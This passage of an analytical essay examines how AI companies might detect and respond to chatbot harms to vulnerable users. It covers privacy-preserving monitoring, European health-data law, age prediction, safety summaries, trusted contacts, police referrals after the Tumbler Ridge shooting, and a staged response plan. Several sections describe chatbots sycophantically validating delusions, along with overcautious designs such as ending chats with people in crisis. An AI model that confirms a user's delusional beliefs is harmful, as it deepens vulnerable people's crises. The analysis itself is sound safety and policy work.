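In the random sample, noise turns a nearly convincing rise into one that could easily be due to chance. In the distressed sample, it makes almost no difference, and both counts are far above the minimum. A company can therefore often protect privacy and still get an early warning if it samples the at-risk group heavily and publishes only totals.

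Finding a harm that nobody has thought to count is harder. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with differential privacy and compared it with a non-private version. At the weakest privacy setting, the private version covered 72 per cent of the topics the other found, in about 3,700 groups. At the strongest, it covered 8 per cent, in about 300 groups. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

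Large groups are much easier to detect under privacy protections. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making images. They could describe roughly 800 kinds of use, even with a very strict total epsilon of 0.04 and after dropping groups of fewer than 50. But image trends involve thousands of people, and an early warning system has to find problems while they still affect few.

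The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. The 19 people in the earlier study of delusional chat logs had about 250 conversations each. If a sample with an epsilon of 0.04 included all 250 of one person's conversations, the epsilon for that person would be 250 times as large, or 10. Including that person could then make some results 22,000 times more likely, which means the guarantee would give them very little protection. The heaviest users would have the weakest protection unless the company took only one conversation from each user.

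Subtraction can also expose small groups. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium. The system has hidden the last category, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

### Flags, phones, donated logs and panels

Since totals can't follow a person over time, a company might combine them with one of four other methods.

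| Method | What it keeps | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived flag | A mark that expires after, say, a week, and a permanent total | The chatbot can respond at once | Can't distinguish one person with four crises from four people with one |
| On-device detection | A yes-or-no answer from each phone | The company never receives a reliable label | Needs an enormous number of phones |
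| Donated chat logs | Whole conversations, with consent | Shows how a belief developed | Few donors, who may be unusual |
| Consenting panel | Repeated answers about sleep, mood and use | Shows what happens after people close the app | Slow and expensive |

A temporary flag suits temporary vulnerabilities, such as a week of bad sleep. For the flag to be temporary in practice, the company would have to delete it from backups and keep it out of advertising and training data.

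In on-device detection, software on the user's phone looks for signs of distress and sends only the result to the company. To protect each user, the phone could give the wrong answer a quarter of the time, so that no single answer proves anything. Suppose 700 of 1,000,000 users are in crisis. The company could correct for the known error rate, but its estimate would typically be off by about 870, which is more than the 700 it was trying to measure. With 100 million phones, the estimate would be 70,000, give or take 8,700, which is useful. The method also protects users less than it seems to when the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because the company receives the conversation anyway.

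Donated logs provide the most detail, but they also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. For example, a man's logs may include his wife's medical history. Donors should be able to remove passages, and researchers should record how much donors remove.

Anthropic already has some of what a panel would need. The privacy terms for its interview studies allow it to combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and to compare the answers of people who take part more than once. For a safety panel, an outside team should hold the names, for the same reason that only treatment centres could link names to records in the American haemophilia programme.

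### Inferred health data in European law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, prohibits processing data about an identifiable person's health unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent and, under further conditions, public health work and scientific research. Another exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it would be a poor basis for monitoring everyone.

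The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly. In August 2022 it held that the law's special protection covers facts that someone could infer, in a case where publishing a partner's name might reveal a person's sexual orientation. In a July 2023 case about Meta, it said the prohibition on processing such data applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In October 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might be buying for someone else.

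By this reasoning, a flag for possible psychosis on a user's account would probably count as health data even if it were a false alarm. Renaming the flag "risk level 3" would not change that if staff knew what level 3 meant. It is less clear whether a record of late-night use would count, because people stay up for many reasons. None of the three cases concerned a chatbot, so a court might rule differently in a case about one.

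Truly anonymous totals fall outside the regulation, but a company has to process identifiable conversations to produce them, and that processing needs its own legal basis. Anthropic's appendix cites three tests for anonymity from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about them, or infer anything specific about them.

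### Whether anonymous monitoring can help anyone

One objection is that a company can't help people it refuses to identify. For some purposes that is true. If users had 10,000 harmful conversations yesterday, an accurate count wouldn't let the company contact someone who is about to die, and it wouldn't comfort a parent whose child had one of those conversations.

But a company can provide much of the help without identifying anyone. In the hypothetical trial above, withdrawing the new version would prevent about 60 injuries for every 10,000 distressed users, including injuries to people no software had flagged. If the company instead tried to identify and contact distressed users, it would miss some of them and leave the fault in place.

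A chatbot can also help a user at risk without creating a record about them. If a user writes that they have not slept for three days and have been chosen for a mission, the chatbot can decline to agree that they have been chosen, suggest rest and give the number of a crisis line. The software has to recognise the danger during the conversation, but it doesn't have to store that assessment afterwards.

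In some emergencies, someone may need to contact a user's family or the police. A company should run any service that does this separately from its statistical monitoring, with different staff and a published threshold for making contact. If users believe that any sign of distress could lead to a police visit, they will probably hide those signs, and the company will lose its early warning.

### People with lived experience

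People who have been through a crisis are well placed to judge which kinds of monitoring they would have tolerated and which would have made them hide. Roux helped write the typology of AI-related delusions as a member of Harvard's Digital Patient Advisory Board. Au Yeung and colleagues want people with lived experience to join psychiatrists and AI researchers in a formal consensus process to settle a working definition. Anthropic consulted experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties when it developed Clio, but their concerns may be quite different from those of a person who has been psychotic.

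People from the at-risk groups should be involved while decisions are still open. Before monitoring begins, they could help decide which patterns to count, how long to keep a flag, what a flag may trigger, and how to word the results. They might object to a report headed "delusional users" but accept "conversations in which the chatbot confirmed a frightening belief". They should also see the results and be free to publish a disagreement, because a company can easily consult them and then ignore their advice.

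Such a group will also leave some people out. Those who join are likely to have recovered and to believe that a chatbot harmed them. Someone who thinks the chatbot saved their life may not join for fear of losing access to it, and someone who is still deluded may see the project as proof of a conspiracy. The company should also consult relatives, who supplied almost half of the Human Line Project reports, but their interests can conflict with the user's. A mother may want an alert at the first sign of trouble, while her adult son would stop talking to anyone if he knew she might get one. The company should ask users and relatives separately and publish both sets of answers.

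## Deciding what to do once a signal appears

A warning system that depends on vulnerable users detects a danger only after some of them have been hurt, and other people then benefit from their injuries. The moral objection is that this treats vulnerable people as detectors. The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because the company looking for harm also sells the product that causes it, and few of its users have agreed to serve as a warning to others.

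The usual reply is that the injuries would happen anyway and monitoring stops them sooner. Suppose a faulty update injures 100 vulnerable users a week. If the company normally takes 20 weeks to recognise the fault, the update injures 2,000 people. If monitoring reveals it in six weeks, the number falls to 600, and the 1,400 people spared all belong to the group the company was watching.

That reply works only for a company that has already run the tests it reasonably could. If a test on simulated users would have exposed the fault before release, and the company skipped it because it trusted its monitoring, then the monitoring contributed to the other 600 injuries. OpenAI had not run all the tests it reasonably could in April 2025, when none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

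The company should also have a duty to act on what it finds. From 1932 to 1972, US health officials observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment even after penicillin had become standard. The study did not give the men syphilis, but that did not excuse the officials for watching them and doing nothing.

A duty to act has little effect if managers can decide what counts as enough evidence after a signal appears. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI's study with MIT, the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for break reminders. If both teams had agreed beforehand what result would justify a trial of reminders, they could have decided in March 2025 whether to run one.

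Finally, the people being observed have to benefit. If a company learned from deluded users' conversations that its chatbot was dangerous, and responded by closing those users' accounts, it would have used them to protect its reputation without helping them.

### Changing the product for everyone

A company can respond to a signal by withdrawing an update or retraining its model to validate users less, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. Changing the model for everyone protects vulnerable people whom software hasn't identified, without labelling anyone as vulnerable. It makes most sense for a fault that every user encounters, such as sycophancy, and is harder to justify when a harm could affect only a few people. For instance, the drug abacavir is dangerous for people with a certain gene variant, but doctors still prescribe it to patients without that variant.

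If the signal turns out to be false, everyone has gone without a slightly better product for a while, which most people would hardly notice. But some users of GPT-5 felt they had lost a friend, and others rely on chatbots because they have little else. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. For some of them, a chatbot may be the only help available at a given moment.

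A colder model could therefore also cause injuries. In the earlier hypothetical trial, withdrawing the new version prevented about 60 injuries among 10,000 distressed users. Suppose 20,000 other people had come to depend on that version for comfort, and losing it pushed one in 200 of them into a crisis. The withdrawal would then cause 100 injuries. A company that counted only the harms it was trying to prevent would wrongly conclude that the withdrawal had reduced injuries overall.

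The company may be able to avoid this choice, because a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how skilled clinicians acknowledge a patient's pain while gently questioning the distorted beliefs that accompany it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement changed people's judgements about their disputes whether or not the reply sounded human, which also gives some reason for hope. A chatbot might keep its friendly tone but stop agreeing that its user has been chosen for a mission. Nobody has shown that this would satisfy users who miss the older model, and some of them may have valued the agreement itself.

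Withdrawing a new version also gets harder with time, because few people grow attached to an update in four days but many may in six months.

### Treating some users differently

The alternative is to leave the product alone for most people and restrict it for those at greater risk. The largest example is age prediction, which OpenAI began introducing on ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they are active and their patterns of use over time. If the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as depictions of self-harm, romantic role play and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting. It applies the same limits when the model is unsure.

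Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed these users in a separate mode, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. An age prediction can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for years may be moved to the teenage one. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says such users should expect an email and a prompt to verify their age.

Defaulting to the stricter version means fewer errors for teenagers but more for adults. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, 10 million of which belong to teenagers. The table compares two hypothetical settings for the age model.

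| Setting | Teenagers restricted | Teenagers missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 9 million (90%) | 1 million | 4.5 million (5%) | 33% |
| Cautious | 9.5 million (95%) | 0.5 million | 9 million (10%) | 49% |

The cautious setting protects another 500,000 teenagers and inconveniences another 4.5 million adults. OpenAI has not published its real error rates. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have been stuck in teen mode and may need an official ID or a selfie video to prove their age. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called such checks a "privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

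ChatGPT's teenage mode may protect teenagers less than their parents think. The Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the mode launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but other protections failed and some had become worse. The institute worries that parents who believe the safeguards work may stop checking. Age-based rules would also not protect adults, who made up most of the Human Line Project's cases.

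If a company wrongly guesses that an adult is a minor, the adult can correct the mistake with a selfie, but no document proves that a person is not becoming manic. A company that restricted access for users who seemed mentally ill would therefore make mistakes that those users could hardly appeal, and a paranoid user might take the restriction as confirmation of a plot. These are strong reasons to keep such restrictions narrow and temporary, and to apply them to particular topics rather than whole accounts.

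OpenAI plans a blunter restriction for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat may interrupt someone rehearsing an attack, but it may also cut off someone who is frightened by violent thoughts and wants help with them. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ending a conversation with a person in crisis can amount to abandonment, and that a crisis number alone may not be adequate support.

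### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described a less drastic way to treat some users differently. When a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others, a specially trained model can write a short factual note called a safety summary. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations for a limited time, and only when it is relevant to a serious risk.

Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday asks in a new chat how to find out when somebody leaves work. Thursday's question looks harmless on its own. If ChatGPT has a note about Monday's message, it can refuse or try to calm the situation.

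OpenAI tested the summaries together with training that makes ChatGPT give more weight to context within a single conversation. The table shows the reported improvement in safe responses on deliberately difficult cases.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The second row is the better evidence about the summaries, since a single conversation doesn't need a note from an earlier one. Neither row shows how safe ChatGPT became, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 per cent, which would remove one in eight unsafe responses, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would remove three in four.

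In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a false summary can affect a user's later conversations. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small error, or that five in six are perfect and the rest are entirely wrong.

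Users who are at risk gain most from the summaries, since they can keep using ChatGPT and get safer replies. Users with a mistaken summary are worse off. For example, a crime novelist whose plot was mistaken for a real plan may get guarded answers for days without knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but it tested this in everyday chats, so the result is weak evidence about the few people whose summaries are wrong.

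The summaries also leave out delusions, mania and emotional dependence. A user who becomes more convinced over three weeks that ChatGPT is revealing secrets may never mention suicide or violence, so no note would carry over between their conversations.

### Telling a parent or a friend

Contacting another person about a user is a more serious step than changing ChatGPT's replies, because OpenAI can't take the information back. For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI may notify a parent when software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says parents receive only the information they need to support their child and cannot read the conversations. In July the company also began telling parents when it had deactivated a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

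Alerting a parent can bring help from someone who knows and lives with the child. But an alert can make things worse if the parent is the cause of the distress, and a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in the chatbot without confiding in anyone else. The company could reduce this danger by letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school nurse.

Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

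1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up, with no quotations from the chat.

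The user nominates the contact while well, hears about the alert before it goes out, and can remove the contact at any time. This answers most objections to parental alerts. But the design will miss many people most in need. Someone with no close friends has nobody to nominate. A person who has come to distrust their family may delete the contact when an alert is most needed. Relatives would also hear nothing about a growing delusion unless the user mentioned self-harm.

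The promise to review cases within an hour could be hard to keep. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million people a week who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning had a trusted contact, reviewers would have 12,000 cases a week, or about 71 an hour. If each case took ten minutes, twelve people would have to be reviewing at all times, and false alarms would add to that.

### Calling the police

Unlike other third parties, the police can use force. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The company closed the account but told nobody, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious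 physical harm to others".

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. She killed six of them at the local secondary school. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy set out the company's response in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be considered. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses.

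O'Leary wrote that experts had helped refine the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the looser criteria to its old cases as soon as it adopted them. Canada's AI minister later said the company would apply them to old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

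One argument for referring more users to the police is that a wrongly referred user may suffer a frightening visit, while a missed attacker may kill eight people. Police can also combine information that no single company has. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and somebody who knew about this as well as what OpenAI had seen might have judged the danger differently. OpenAI banned her without telling anyone, which reduced what it could learn about her and gave nobody else the information it had.

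Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose reviewers examine 80,000 accounts a year, and 20 of those users will attack someone. With a strict threshold, the reviewers refer 800 users to the police, including 10 of the 20, and with a looser one they refer 4,000, including 15. The looser threshold identifies five more future attackers, but it also means referring 3,195 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 639 for each additional attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do. A chance to prevent a massacre might justify 639 doorstep conversations, but 639 armed raids would probably injure people.

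The case for calling the police about self-harm is much weaker. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minorities who face more police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being committed to hospital. They quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. As far as they know, no AI company refers self-harm cases to the police. That seems right as a general rule, because the person in danger is also the one who might stay silent for fear of the police.

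OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place, so the figure can't show whether the new criteria work. A useful report would say how many accounts reviewers considered, how many they referred, and how many of those the police thought were dangerous. It would also count the people reviewers decided not to refer who later committed serious violence.

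Outsiders can't judge the original decision either. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) says the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence. More than 30 relatives of victims and survivors have also sued. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and it is challenging that order in court, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

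A police referral is based on a prediction about one person, whereas a signal, as the term is used for medicines, concerns a product. The two need separate procedures, because a company might have strong evidence that an update harms distressed users without knowing which of them are in immediate danger.

### A worked response plan

A company can write down in advance how much evidence it needs before taking each measure in response to a signal about a product. Measures that cost less and are easier to undo can be taken on weaker evidence.

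In the plan below, a weak signal is either a handful of detailed reports or a rise of two to three times the usual chance variation. A moderate signal requires both, which reduces false alarms. A strong signal is a rise of more than three times the chance variation in a randomised comparison of versions.

| Measure | How easily undone | Signal needed if harm is severe | Signal needed if harm is mild | Who decides | Review |
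|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read more conversations and question the panel | Nothing to undo | Weak | Weak | Analyst on duty | After 2 days |
| Stop giving the update to more users | Easily | Weak | Moderate | Head of safety | After 7 days |
| Restore the previous version for everyone | Easily at first, less so once users are attached | Moderate | Strong | Head of safety | After 14 days |
| Retrain the model to agree less | Slowly | Strong | Strong | Heads of safety and product together | After 3 months |
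| Apply stricter settings to some users | Easily, but users may have lost trust or support | Strong | Never | A group including outside clinicians and people with lived experience | Ends after 30 days unless renewed |

Suppose a company gives an update to a random half of its users on a Monday. By Friday, five people have written to say that a relative now believes the chatbot has chosen them for a mission. This is a weak signal of severe harm, so the analyst starts investigating and the head of safety stops the update from reaching anyone else.

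A week later, the company finds 290 harmful conversations in a sample of 10,000 from distressed users on the new version, and 240 in an equal sample from distressed users on the old one. The difference is 2.2 times the usual chance variation. Together with the relatives' reports, this is a moderate signal, so the head of safety restores the previous version.

The result could still be chance, as the product team will probably object, and another week with the same difference would raise the figure to 3.1. But if distressed users have 200,000 conversations a week with the new version and the effect is real, waiting that week would allow another 1,000 harmful conversations. If the head of safety thinks there is an even chance that the effect is real, the expected number is 500. The plan should therefore let the chief executive overrule the decision only in writing, with reasons that an outside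 reviewer can read.

Once the update is withdrawn, engineers can try to reproduce the fault on simulated users, without exposing anyone else to it. If they succeed, they can work on a fix and test every later version for the same fault. Otherwise, the company can offer the update again to a small random group at the 14-day review, with the trial set to stop automatically if harmful conversations reach a limit. The review should also count people who did worse after losing the new version. If they outnumber the people the withdrawal protected, the company should look for a fix that keeps what they valued.
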